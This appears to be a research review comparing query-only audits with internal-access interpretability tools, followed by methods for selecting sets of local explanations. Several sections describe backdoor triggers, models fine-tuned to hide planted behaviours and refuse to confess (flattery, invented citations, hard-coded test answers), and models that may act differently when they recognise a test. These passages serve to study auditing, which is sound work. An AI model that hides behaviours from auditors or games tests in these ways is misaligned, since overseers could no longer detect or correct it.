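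Neurons are not clearly better units than transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues found that replacement models made of strongly active neurons did much worse than those made of transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this, but after they trained a simple linear correction, the neuron-based models matched the original model's predictions more closely than the transcoder-based ones. The neurons still reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately, so part of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour. Transcoder features corresponded to specific concepts much better than neurons did. In the test with two-word phrases, 75.6 per cent of the selected transcoder features responded most strongly to the right phrase, compared with almost none of the neurons. It is still uncertain whether the original model uses such phrases as units.

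Bushnaq and colleagues divide the model's own weights into simple pieces rather than imitating its layers. Training aims to keep the model's output the same when any combination of the pieces judged unimportant for an input is partly or wholly removed, including combinations that an opposing program chooses to do the most damage. This discourages splitting one piece into several. When they allowed eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. So far they have applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. With only the important pieces switched on, that model predicted text about as well as it had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training, and a long enough search still found combinations whose removal ruined its output.

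## Whether access to internals improves predictions about a model

An auditor who has a model's weights and activations can also query it, so full access never means less information. Supporters of full access conclude that it leads to a better understanding of the model. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The outputs leave open how the model produces them.
2. The model's internals contain the missing information.
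3. Some readout recovers that information.
4. The recovered information helps with the auditor's task, such as predicting what the model will do with new inputs.

The premises about outputs and internals are fairly easy to defend. The other two need experiments, and since 2025 several groups have compared predictors with and without a readout.

### What the outputs leave open

Suppose two circuits each take two inputs, p and q, and output 1 when exactly one input is 1. The first has an "either" unit and a "both" unit, and outputs 1 when "either" is on and "both" is off. The second has an "only p" unit and an "only q" unit, and outputs 1 when one of them is on.

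| p | q | "Either" | "Both" | "Only p" | "Only q" | Answer of each circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two circuits give the same answers on all four possible inputs, so no query can tell them apart. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the answers, but an engineer who wants to change a circuit needs to know which one it is. Switching off the "both" unit makes the first circuit wrong when both inputs are 1, while switching off the "only q" unit makes the second wrong when only q is 1.

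Real models have too many possible inputs to test them all, so some of their behaviour remains unknown. Suppose a bank's model approves any application that carries a particular reference code, and one application in a million carries it. An auditor who tests 10,000 random applications has a 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1 per cent, chance of including one with the code. A 95 per cent chance requires about three million applications.

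The weights must contain something that responds to the code, and an auditor who understood them could find it. Access to activations and gradients may not help. If the unit that detects the code outputs zero for every ordinary application, its activation and the gradient through it are zero in all 10,000 runs. An auditor who read activations and gradients on those inputs would learn no more about the code than one who read the outputs. An auditor who already suspected reference codes could test them with queries alone.

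### The argument over audits

Casper and colleagues argue that query-only audits are unreliable at finding backdoors and other rare failures that ordinary test sets miss, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on the tested cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Queries also don't let an auditor study the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks harmful answers, for example, the auditor cannot tell how the model behind it behaves.

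An auditor can use gradients to search for failures rather than wait to come across them. One backward pass shows how to change every input at once, while estimating the same gradient from output scores takes at least one extra query per input. Casper and colleagues say that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found through gradient searches on open models and also worked on the closed ones. An auditor who can train the model further can also check whether a few training examples bring back harmful abilities.

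These are strong arguments about finding failures, which is a different task from explaining or predicting ordinary behaviour. For explanation, Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. Queries can find examples of this but cannot rule it out. If a classifier could not tell conservative from liberal users by the model's activations, that would be better evidence that the model does not adapt to their politics. But a model that has just read "I am a conservative" will probably represent that fact even if it does not use it, so this test will seldom provide such evidence.

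*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* starts from what auditors can do in practice. A query test works on any system with the same kinds of inputs and outputs, even after the developer changes the architecture. It is easy to repeat and reveals few trade secrets. Training data and procedures are weaker evidence, because the same data or procedure can produce models that behave differently. The paper treats query access as a minimum that is sometimes insufficient, for instance when an investigator needs to know what the developers intended.

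It also connects access to the burden of proof. If the law presumes that a system complies until an auditor proves otherwise, the company benefits from disclosing as little as possible. If the company must instead prove that its system complies, it has a reason to offer more access. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to limit the risk of leaks, such as letting auditors run their own analyses through an interface that never releases the weights. Measuring how much more access improves an auditor's predictions requires an experiment.

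### A limit on what a readout can add

A model's weights and an input determine the probability of each output, so the weights contain the information needed to predict the output. But nobody can read billions of weights directly, so an auditor works with a readout that keeps only some of that information.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a readout can improve predictions. Let Y be the model's yes-or-no answer to a new input X. The auditor already has D, a record of earlier queries and answers, and V, any explanation the model has given in words. W is the readout. For the best possible predictor,

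0 ≤ accuracy with W − accuracy without W ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average, for someone who already has D, V and X. If the readout contains only information already in the queries and the explanation, this term and the gain are both zero.

Suppose a bank's model comes with an accurate explanation that it refuses applicants whose income is less than 1.6 times their debt. The explanation and a new application already determine the model's decision, so a readout of its internals can't improve the prediction. If there is no explanation and several rules fit the model's recorded decisions, a readout that identifies the right rule can help. To raise prediction accuracy by five percentage points, a readout must contain at least 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits) of information. This small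 amount is necessary but not sufficient, because the information may be in a form that nobody can use.

The lower limit of zero also applies only to the best possible predictor, who ignores a useless readout. A real predictor can be misled by one and do worse than without it.

When an auditor with an internal-access tool discovers a model's secret, researchers credit the tool, although a well-chosen question might have been enough to reveal it. Zhong and colleagues call this the *elicitation confounder*. To avoid it, an experiment must compare the auditor with someone who has the same answers and explanations but no tool.

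### Pando: ten answers and one readout

Zhong and colleagues made this comparison with Pando, the benchmark introduced earlier. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. Each of the 720 resulting models learned its own decision tree from 100,000 examples. A third of the models learned only the decisions, a third also learned to give the true reason, and a third also learned to give a confident false reason that named only fields the tree did not use.

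GPT-5.1 then received ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's decisions, plus at most one other source of information, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 used this rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. To obtain the model's stated reason, the experimenters began its reply with the decision and the word "because" and let it continue. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with a margin of error of about two points.

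| Information besides the ten answers | Models with no explanation | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

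When the models' explanations of their own behavior were true, predictors who saw them did at least as well as predictors given any readout. When the explanations were false, predictors who saw them did worse than those who saw only the ten answers. RelP, the relevance-patching method from the previous section, scored about the same in all three conditions, which is useful to an auditor who doesn't know whether to believe the model's explanations. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any condition.

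RelP's gain of 4.7 points on models with no explanation depends partly on how well the predictor used the ten answers. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that samples decision trees consistent with the answers and takes a majority vote. The program uses no internals but assumes that the rule is a decision tree. It scored 77.1 per cent on models with no explanation. On models with false explanations, it scored 78.5 per cent and RelP scored 78.7. Some of the information RelP gave GPT-5.1 was therefore available from the queries, at least to a method that assumes the right kind of rule.

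With only three answers, RelP's lead was about ten points when explanations were absent or false, and it shrank as the number of answers increased. All the queries were random, but a real auditor could change one field at a time and see whether the decision flips, which would probably reduce the lead further.

For models with no explanation, RelP also improved the identification of relevant fields much more than it improved predictions. Zhong and colleagues scored how well each predicted rule named the right fields using F1, which combines precision and recall, and RelP raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent. The difference was largest for trees that used four fields, where the gain was 22.7 points in naming fields but only 3.6 in predictions. Such a tree has 15 splits, and knowing which fields matter doesn't give the thresholds or the way the splits combine. RelP would therefore help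 an auditor who only wants to know whether a model uses race more than one who has to predict individual decisions.

### Why most of the readouts failed

Gradient-based scores in Pando depended mostly on whether the tree used a field, while most other readouts depended mostly on which field it was. Zhong and colleagues measured this difference on five fields in 80 of the car-buying models.

| Readout | Variation explained by the field's identity | Further variation explained by its use in the rule |
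|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, raw activity | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The auditor can already see each field's name in the input, so in the formula's terms, the logit lens contains plenty of information but almost none about the answer. Combining sparse autoencoder features with gradients removed the bias towards particular fields but left no useful signal.

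One possible reason is that the experimenters used feature dictionaries from Gemma Scope, which were built for the published Gemma 2 models. Dictionaries trained on the fine-tuned models might have done better. However, Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, a coding agent, search for improvements by testing 78 variants over about 25 hours, including some with sparse autoencoder features, attention weights and hidden states. The best variant improved on RelP by only one or two points and used no new source of information.

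### Descriptions that come from the describer

Some newer readouts use a language model, known as a *verbaliser*, to describe activations in sentences. This makes it harder to know whether the information in a description comes from the activations or from the verbaliser's own training. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation from the target model into another run of a language model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations.

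Earlier researchers had evaluated these methods on simple facts, such as a country's currency. The target model processes a text that mentions the country, and the verbaliser has to name the currency from the target model's activations. Li and colleagues added a comparison in which an ordinary copy of the model was given only the text and the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, this copy was right 64 per cent of the time, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes was right 38 per cent of the time. With Ministral 8B, the copy scored 68 per cent, LIT 61 per cent and Patchscopes 27 per cent.

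Activations can contain enough of the original text for a verbaliser to answer from that text alone. To check this, the researchers trained a separate model to rebuild the text from one layer's activations. An ordinary model that answered from the rebuilt text equalled or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of fact, so a high score on this test does not show that the verbaliser has extracted the target model's knowledge.

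Li and colleagues then gave the target model knowledge that the verbaliser could not have. They invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. When the attributes fitted stereotypes about the person's name, LIT got the country right 72 per cent of the time. After the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3 per cent. When both the names and the attributes were fantasy, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on every question.

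In the reverse test, the verbaliser had learned the fantasy facts and the target model had not, so a faithful description would contain none of them. The verbaliser still gave the fantasy answer 12 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the method and the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses explain some of this, but the rest must have come from the verbaliser's own knowledge.

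The verbalisers may have failed because the target model's activations in the layers tested contained little information about the facts, even though its weights had stored them. In one version of the experiment, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations scored only 18 to 38 per cent, about the same as the verbalisers. The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and larger verbalisers may behave differently.

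### AuditBench: what an agent does with the evidence

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) let an auditing agent choose its queries and decide how to use a tool, which the predictor in Pando could not do. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

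The researchers varied the training because it might affect how easy the behaviour was to find. Half of the models learned the behaviour from chats that demonstrated it and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, some only by imitating replies that revealed nothing and others by a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents originally confessed in response to about half of the test prompts, and in response to about 2 per cent after KTO.

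With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools needed only queries:

- *Text completion* removes the chat format and lets the model continue a piece of raw text. Success rose to 58.0 per cent.
- *User sampling* has the model write the user's side of a conversation. Success rose to 53.2 per cent.
- *Prefilling* starts the model's reply with words that the agent chooses. Success rose to 51.6 per cent.

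In each case, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the tool and returned all the results to the agent. When the agent wrote its own prompts, the same three techniques gave 34.5 to 35.0 per cent, no better than chat. The improvement therefore came from using the techniques well, so AuditBench does not purely compare queries with internals. Nobody knows how much a similar effort would have improved the internal-access tools, although their developers filtered and refined the outputs.

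Activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about activations, were among the best internal-access tools. They tied with a form of *steering* that adds a vector to the activations to push the model towards confessing. Each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little. Steering the model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the model began to admit to faults it did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

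The benefit of internal access depended heavily on the training:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training not to confess | Average change with internal-access tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Chats | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Chats | KTO | −3.8 points |

The average for the first row includes honesty steering, which scored 11 points lower than chat. The other four tools averaged about 51 per cent, against 40.2 for chat, so they were clearly useful on these models. A benchmark with only this kind of model would have made internal access look much more useful. On models trained with chats and KTO, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

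Results can vary greatly between behaviours. In one case, a model was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which surfaced features related to AI governance, in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with the best query-only tools.

Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. As in the example of the bank's reference code, the model behaves normally unless a particular detail appears. None of the internal-access tools helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then tested how it treated such users. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained with documents and 14 of 16 on one trained with chats. Random queries would be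 a poor way to find such a trigger, but queries that ask the model to generate text like its training data can reveal it.

### Useful evidence that the agent did not use

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested them without an agent. They ran each tool on a model and asked a language model whether the output contained information that would identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*. They suggest three causes.

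Agents often neglected good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Agents with prefilling tended to start the model's replies with words it would probably have chosen anyway.

Tools also distracted agents from better strategies. Petri, an automated auditing program, gave agents summaries of its own conversations with the model. Agents that read them asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. Overall success fell to 30.9 per cent.

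Finally, agents failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model wrote fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming competitions, a relevant clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

Petri's output was ordinary text from conversations, so the gap is not limited to tools that use model internals. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger agent may make better use of the same evidence. But the result limits what standalone tests of a readout can establish, because a tool's output can contain the answer and still lower the chance that an auditor finds it.

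### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The best result for internal access comes from comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 planted-behaviour models. Some had learned false facts, some gave dangerous advice, some kept a word secret and one had a preference for cats. The method has three steps:

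1. Feed 10,000 samples of unrelated web text to the original model and the fine-tuned one.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five positions, and average the differences over all the samples.
3. Convert each average into related words, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes.

For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". When the difference was added to its activations, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a text about baking cakes.

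GPT-5 then tried to identify what each model had learned. Given the words, the altered texts and five further queries, it identified the general subject for 91 per cent of the models. With the words and altered texts alone, it did so for 82 per cent. Without them, it identified the subject for 39 per cent, even with 50 queries. It got most of the details right for 30 per cent of the models when it had the words and altered texts, compared with 1 per cent when it did not.

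All four premises hold here. The models' replies often did not reveal what they had learned, their activations did, a simple readout recovered it, and the agent used it well. Still, Minder and colleagues present the finding mainly as a warning. When every training example concerns the same subject, the model can reduce its errors by keeping that subject active even on unrelated text. Removing the activation difference made models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. In two of the three models tested, it also made them better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace were a form of overfitting.

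The trace is also easy to remove. Adding one unrelated text to the training data for every ten relevant ones weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer identify the subject reliably. Some models then learned the false facts less well, and this effect was much larger for Llama 3.2 1B than for the others. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

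### What planted behaviours can and cannot test

Planted behaviours allow a fair comparison of several tools on the same model because the experimenter knows the right answer. Without them, researchers could not have shown that the logit lens responds more to the names of fields than to their use, or that a verbaliser's explanations include facts that come from the verbaliser itself.

Success on a model with a planted behaviour is weaker evidence because the tool may have detected traces of the planting, as it did with the baking model. Behaviours that emerge from broad training may leave no such traces. Results can also change with the training method, as they did in AuditBench. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds the same dependence in other planted models. A tool that works on one kind of planted model therefore needs testing on several others, preferably with unrelated data mixed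 into their training.

Zhong and colleagues argue that failure is more informative than success. If a readout cannot recover a rule with four labelled fields from a small model, it is unlikely to recover a subtler rule from a larger one. This is reasonable but not certain, because fine-tuning may store a rule in an unusual way that existing tools were not built to read, and those tools might more easily read behaviours learned during the main training. Testing this requires studying behaviours that researchers did not deliberately train into the model.

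### CHIVE: behaviours that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system for finding such behaviours and testing what causes them. CHIVE samples 30 replies to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

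In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one reply, so the original names had evidently caused it.

Each experiment became a prediction task in which Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour substantially. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it had changed it by 15 or less. Even the edits whose answer was "no" were plausible causes of a change, because they came from ideas the investigating model had thought worth testing.

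Some predictors could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of these tools clearly improved the predictions. The researchers measured this by AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, the tools changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every confidence interval included zero.

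The result held for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the prompts and settings, without success. They had kept only claims with a concrete cause that they expected to be predictable. This filtering might have favoured a predictor that only read the conversation, but the tools did not help on the unfiltered claims either.

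The predictors did use the tools' output, but the gains and losses cancelled out. For the randomNum mistake, the autoencoder's description included "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which correctly pointed the predictor towards the names. Other outputs missed the cause or suggested a wrong one. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see both. For edits that changed the behaviour, only 0.6 per cent of the autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated that the relevant part of the prompt caused it.

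This fits Pando's finding that readouts of activations mostly reflected the input. It also explains why the same tools can do better on models with planted behaviours. A secret word or an implanted interest in baking shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. When a natural behaviour depends on something in the prompt, that concept is expected to show up anyway, and the auditor needs to know how the model uses it.

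All three CHIVE tools read activations. CHIVE did not test gradient methods such as RelP, the best readout in Pando. CHIVE also did not let predictors change activations, because that comes close to running the experiment whose outcome they had to predict. The negative result therefore applies to reading activations and leaves open whether gradients or weight analysis would help with natural behaviours.

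### Suggesting causes and settling questions that queries cannot

Supporters often say these tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at testing them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, apparently because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. They described each behaviour to two models trained too early to have seen these cases, and asked them to guess the cause. In every case, the cause found with the tool was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts, and usually in every attempt.

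This suggests that good hypotheses are often available without internal access. But the test was small, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have affected what they mentioned. A tool can also draw attention to a behaviour that nobody has noticed, which guessing from a description cannot do.

CHIVE also favours queries more fundamentally, because anyone who can edit the prompt can find the right answer by running the edited version. In a comment published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a co-author calls the test fair and the result a reason to think less of the tools, but says the test does not cover the best case for them. For example, a model might avoid harming someone only because it has recognised a safety test. To check this with queries, researchers would need a version of the scenario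 that the model believes is real, which may be almost impossible to create when the harm is extreme. A similar problem arises if a model deliberately gives answers with flaws too subtle for people to detect.

Internal access could be most valuable in these situations, but they are also where researchers are least able to check a readout. Saying that a model "knew" it was in a test usually matters because it implies that the model would otherwise have acted differently. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the tools failed to support this kind of causal claim in CHIVE. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive until an intervention confirms them. They also note that most case studies in developers' published safety reports lack a comparison with someone who read only the conversation, so readers generally cannot tell how much the tool added.

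## Selecting a set of explanations after they have been extracted

Most of the methods so far explain one output or one activation at a time. Explaining a whole model takes many such explanations, and people usually assemble them in two stages. A program first produces hundreds of local explanations, for example by running LIME on several hundred cases, and then picks out a few for someone to read. A typical score for a candidate set combines four of the criteria described earlier:

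score = a × fidelity + b × coverage − c × size − d × overlap

The user sets the weights a to d. Many methods fix the size in advance instead of penalising it.

Suppose a user wants two explanations for six cases and has three candidates. P covers cases 1 to 3, Q covers 4 to 6, and R covers 2 to 5. A program that adds one explanation at a time picks R first, because R covers the most cases. Adding either P or Q then covers only one more case, for a total of five. A program that compares whole pairs picks P and Q, which cover all six cases without overlapping.

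### How much a one-at-a-time choice can lose

Comparing whole sets soon becomes impractical, since 100 candidates form about 75 million different sets of five. Most programs therefore use the one-at-a-time method, called *greedy* selection. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, rely on a result from 1978 that limits the loss. If k is the number of explanations chosen,

greedy coverage ≥ [1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k] × best possible coverage

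The factor is 0.75 for two explanations and 0.67 for five, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. This is because adding all of the best k explanations to the greedy set would make up its shortfall from the optimum, so at least one of them must make up at least 1/k of it. The greedy program always adds an explanation at least that good. In the example, R leaves a shortfall of two cases, so the next choice must add at least one case.

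The guarantee holds only if adding an explanation never lowers the score, and adds at least as much to a set as to any larger set that contains it. An empty set must also score zero, and the only restriction can be on the number of explanations. Coverage meets these conditions, but a score that subtracts points for overlap does not, because adding an explanation can lower it.

For average error, the guarantee applies to the improvement, not the error itself. If the starting error is 1 and the best set would reduce it to 0.1, the greedy set must achieve at least 63 per cent of that 0.9 improvement, so its error could still be 0.43, more than four times that of the best set.

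Greedy selection usually does better than this. Seppäläinen and colleagues compared it with the exact optimum on four datasets, choosing five of 100 LIME explanations. The greedy set's coverage averaged 97 to 99 per cent of the optimum. When they selected for low error instead, the greedy set's error was 1.25 to 2.08 times the optimum on the data used for selection, but at most 1.2 times on new data.

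### Covering features or covering cases

*Submodular pick*, the selection method published with LIME, chooses explanations to cover features instead of cases. It scores each feature's importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across all the explanations. It then greedily selects explanations that together include the most important features, which avoids showing a user several explanations about the same few words. In a test, crowd workers shown these explanations were better at picking the more reliable of two text classifiers than those shown a random selection.

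However, the method ignores whether a weight is positive or negative. If two explanations list the same features, but income counts towards approval in one and against it in the other, the second adds nothing to the score. The method also doesn't check whether the chosen explanations together predict the model's outputs.

*Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) selects the set of at most K explanations that covers the most cases, provided that each explanation has a fidelity of at least φ. Each explanation covers only cases within a fixed distance of the one it was built for. The selection is made by an integer program, here an optimisation problem whose variables are all 0 or 1. If φ is 0.9, an explanation needs nine correct predictions to offset each mistake. In the published equations, though, the solver also selects which nearby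 cases count as covered. It can therefore leave out cases that an explanation gets wrong, which makes the fidelity condition weaker than it looks.

One test of the integer program used a random forest that sorted people in a Parkinson's study into five groups by the course of the disease. With φ at 0.9, the chosen set reached about 90 per cent fidelity but covered only 40 to 50 per cent of cases. Decision trees fitted to the whole dataset covered every case, with about 70 per cent fidelity. These figures don't show which method explains the same patients better, because the trees may also have done well on the cases that the set covered. On the simpler task of predicting whether a person had the disease, the integer program did not outperform the trees.

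### ExplainReduce

ExplainReduce, the method of Seppäläinen and colleagues, starts from a table of every explanation's error on every case. A case counts as covered if at least one chosen explanation comes within a set tolerance of the model's output. One version of the method maximises coverage, another minimises average error, and a balanced version maximises

utility = λ × coverage + (1 − λ) × (starting error − error) / starting error

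with λ normally at 0.5. Changing λ made little difference to the results.

The tests used twelve datasets, six with numerical outputs and six with class labels. The datasets ranged in size from 2,059 used cars to 266,421 simulated particle jets, and covered subjects such as air quality, life expectancy and spam. The target models included random forests, neural networks and boosted trees. Some of the local explanations came from querying the model, as in LIME, and others from its gradients.

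On most of the datasets, five explanations had about the same error on new cases as the full set of 500, and sometimes a lower one. Using more than five helped little. The balanced version covered almost as many cases as the version that maximised coverage alone. To measure stability, the researchers applied each case's explanation to that case's five nearest neighbours, and the small sets again did about as well as the full one. Small sets can do better than the full one, probably because an explanation fitted to a single case may fail on its neighbours, while selection favours explanations that work for many cases.

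In one experiment, the data came from four clusters, each with its own known linear formula, and the selected explanations closely matched these formulas.

ExplainReduce generally matched or beat submodular pick and the integer program on both error and coverage. It ran in seconds, while the integer program took hundreds or thousands of seconds. But a set of local explanations is not always best. On census income data, a single linear model for everyone had a lower error on new cases than the full set of local explanations, although it covered only about 60 per cent of cases.

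This definition of coverage can also make a set look better than it is, because the program already has the model's output when it chooses which explanation applies. For yes-or-no decisions, a set containing only "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone" would cover every case without error. The tests on new cases are fairer, since each new case gets the explanation assigned to the most similar training case. But a reader who has only the five explanations still cannot tell which one applies to a given person.

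### Rules chosen together

Rules avoid this problem because each one states its own conditions. In 2016, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, proposed a way to choose all the rules of a set together. They designed it as a classifier, but it can also explain another model if that model supplies the labels. From a pool of candidate rules, the program looks for the set with the highest weighted sum of seven rewards:

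- few rules
- few conditions in each rule
- little overlap between rules for the same class
- little overlap between rules for different classes
- at least one rule for every class
- few cases that a rule puts in the wrong class
- many cases that at least one rule classifies correctly

Adding a rule can lower this score, so the guarantee for greedy selection does not apply. The method instead uses a local search that can also remove rules, and its expected score is at least about two-fifths of the best possible. This guarantee is weak because the method subtracts each penalty from a large constant to keep every reward positive, and a set with no rules receives these constants in full. With 1,000 cases, 100 candidate sets of conditions and equal weights, the two overlap rewards give an empty set 20 million points, while classifying every case correctly earns 1,000. An empty set would therefore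 meet the two-fifths guarantee, so the evidence for the method has to come from its experiments.

The method produced 12 rules from the records of about 150,000 patients with six diseases, while CN2, an older method that adds rules one at a time, produced 38. CN2 was somewhat more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.61, where 0.5 is random guessing. The two methods optimize different objectives, so joint selection may explain only part of the difference in the number of rules.

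Forty-seven students then saw either the decision set or a decision list, in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. When the students described a disease from the rules, 81 per cent of descriptions based on the set were right, compared with 17 per cent for the list. Correct descriptions took an average of 113 seconds with the set and 397 with the list. On true-or-false questions, accuracy was 97 per cent with the set and 82 per cent with the list. The study is good evidence that unordered rules are easier to read, but it didn't test whether choosing the rules together helped.

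*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) adapted the idea to explain a trained model. Its method, MUSE, produces rules on two levels. An outer condition picks out a subgroup, such as smokers who do not exercise, and inner rules describe the model's decisions within it. The objective rewards agreement with the target model, coverage, few conditions, little overlap between rules, and the use of different features on the two levels. The experiments allowed at most 20 rules, seven conditions in any one part of a rule, and five subgroups.

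In a user study, 33 people answered questions about a neural network that diagnosed depression, each using one of three explanations. Another 11 people used MUSE explanations whose subgroups matched the question.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 83.7% | 368.5 seconds |
| Decision set | 89.2% | 231.1 seconds |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160.1 seconds |
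| MUSE, matched to the question | 98.3% | 78.3 seconds |

The groups were small, and the researchers marked the answers against the explanation rather than the network. The study therefore shows how easily people could read each explanation, but not how accurately it described the network.

A separate experiment is more relevant to joint selection. The researchers modified the two older methods to work in stages, first dividing people into subgroups by every combination of the chosen features and then learning rules within each subgroup. At equal fidelity, MUSE needed 22 per cent fewer rules than the staged decision sets and 38 per cent fewer than the staged decision lists. Some of this reduction may come from MUSE's ability to ignore unnecessary subgroups, which is itself an advantage of choosing subgroups and rules together.

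### Limits set by the candidates

A selection method can choose only from the candidate explanations it is given. If Q were missing from the six-case example, even an exact search could find no better pair than P and R, which cover only five cases.

In the comparison of greedy and exact selection, exact selection raised coverage by one or two percentage points. Even the best set of five available explanations covered only 80 to 87 per cent of cases on average. A user would need a larger set or better candidates to cover the rest.

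Better candidates can improve the selected set. Li and colleagues kept the integer program the same but replaced LIME's explanations with ones from their own method, which first filters out features that carry little information about the model's output. Fidelity rose by about 4 per cent when the forest predicted two classes, and coverage rose by about 5 per cent when it predicted five. Adding more candidates of the same kind helps less. In the ExplainReduce tests, error soon stopped falling as the number of local explanations grew, so the researchers settled on 500.

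The pool can also exclude rare cases, because both rule methods consider only conditions that hold for at least 1 per cent of the data. In the decision set for about 150,000 patients, no rule could therefore describe a group of fewer than about 1,500. MUSE joins two such conditions in each rule, so a rule can apply to a smaller group, but each condition must still meet the 1 per cent minimum.

Methods with access to a model's internals can extract candidate explanations that querying the model might miss. For example, the random-forest method of Zhang and colleagues starts from every branch, including those that apply to few cases. But one of its filters keeps the rules that apply to the most training cases, so the method can extract a rare rule and then discard it.

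### Small groups behind a good average

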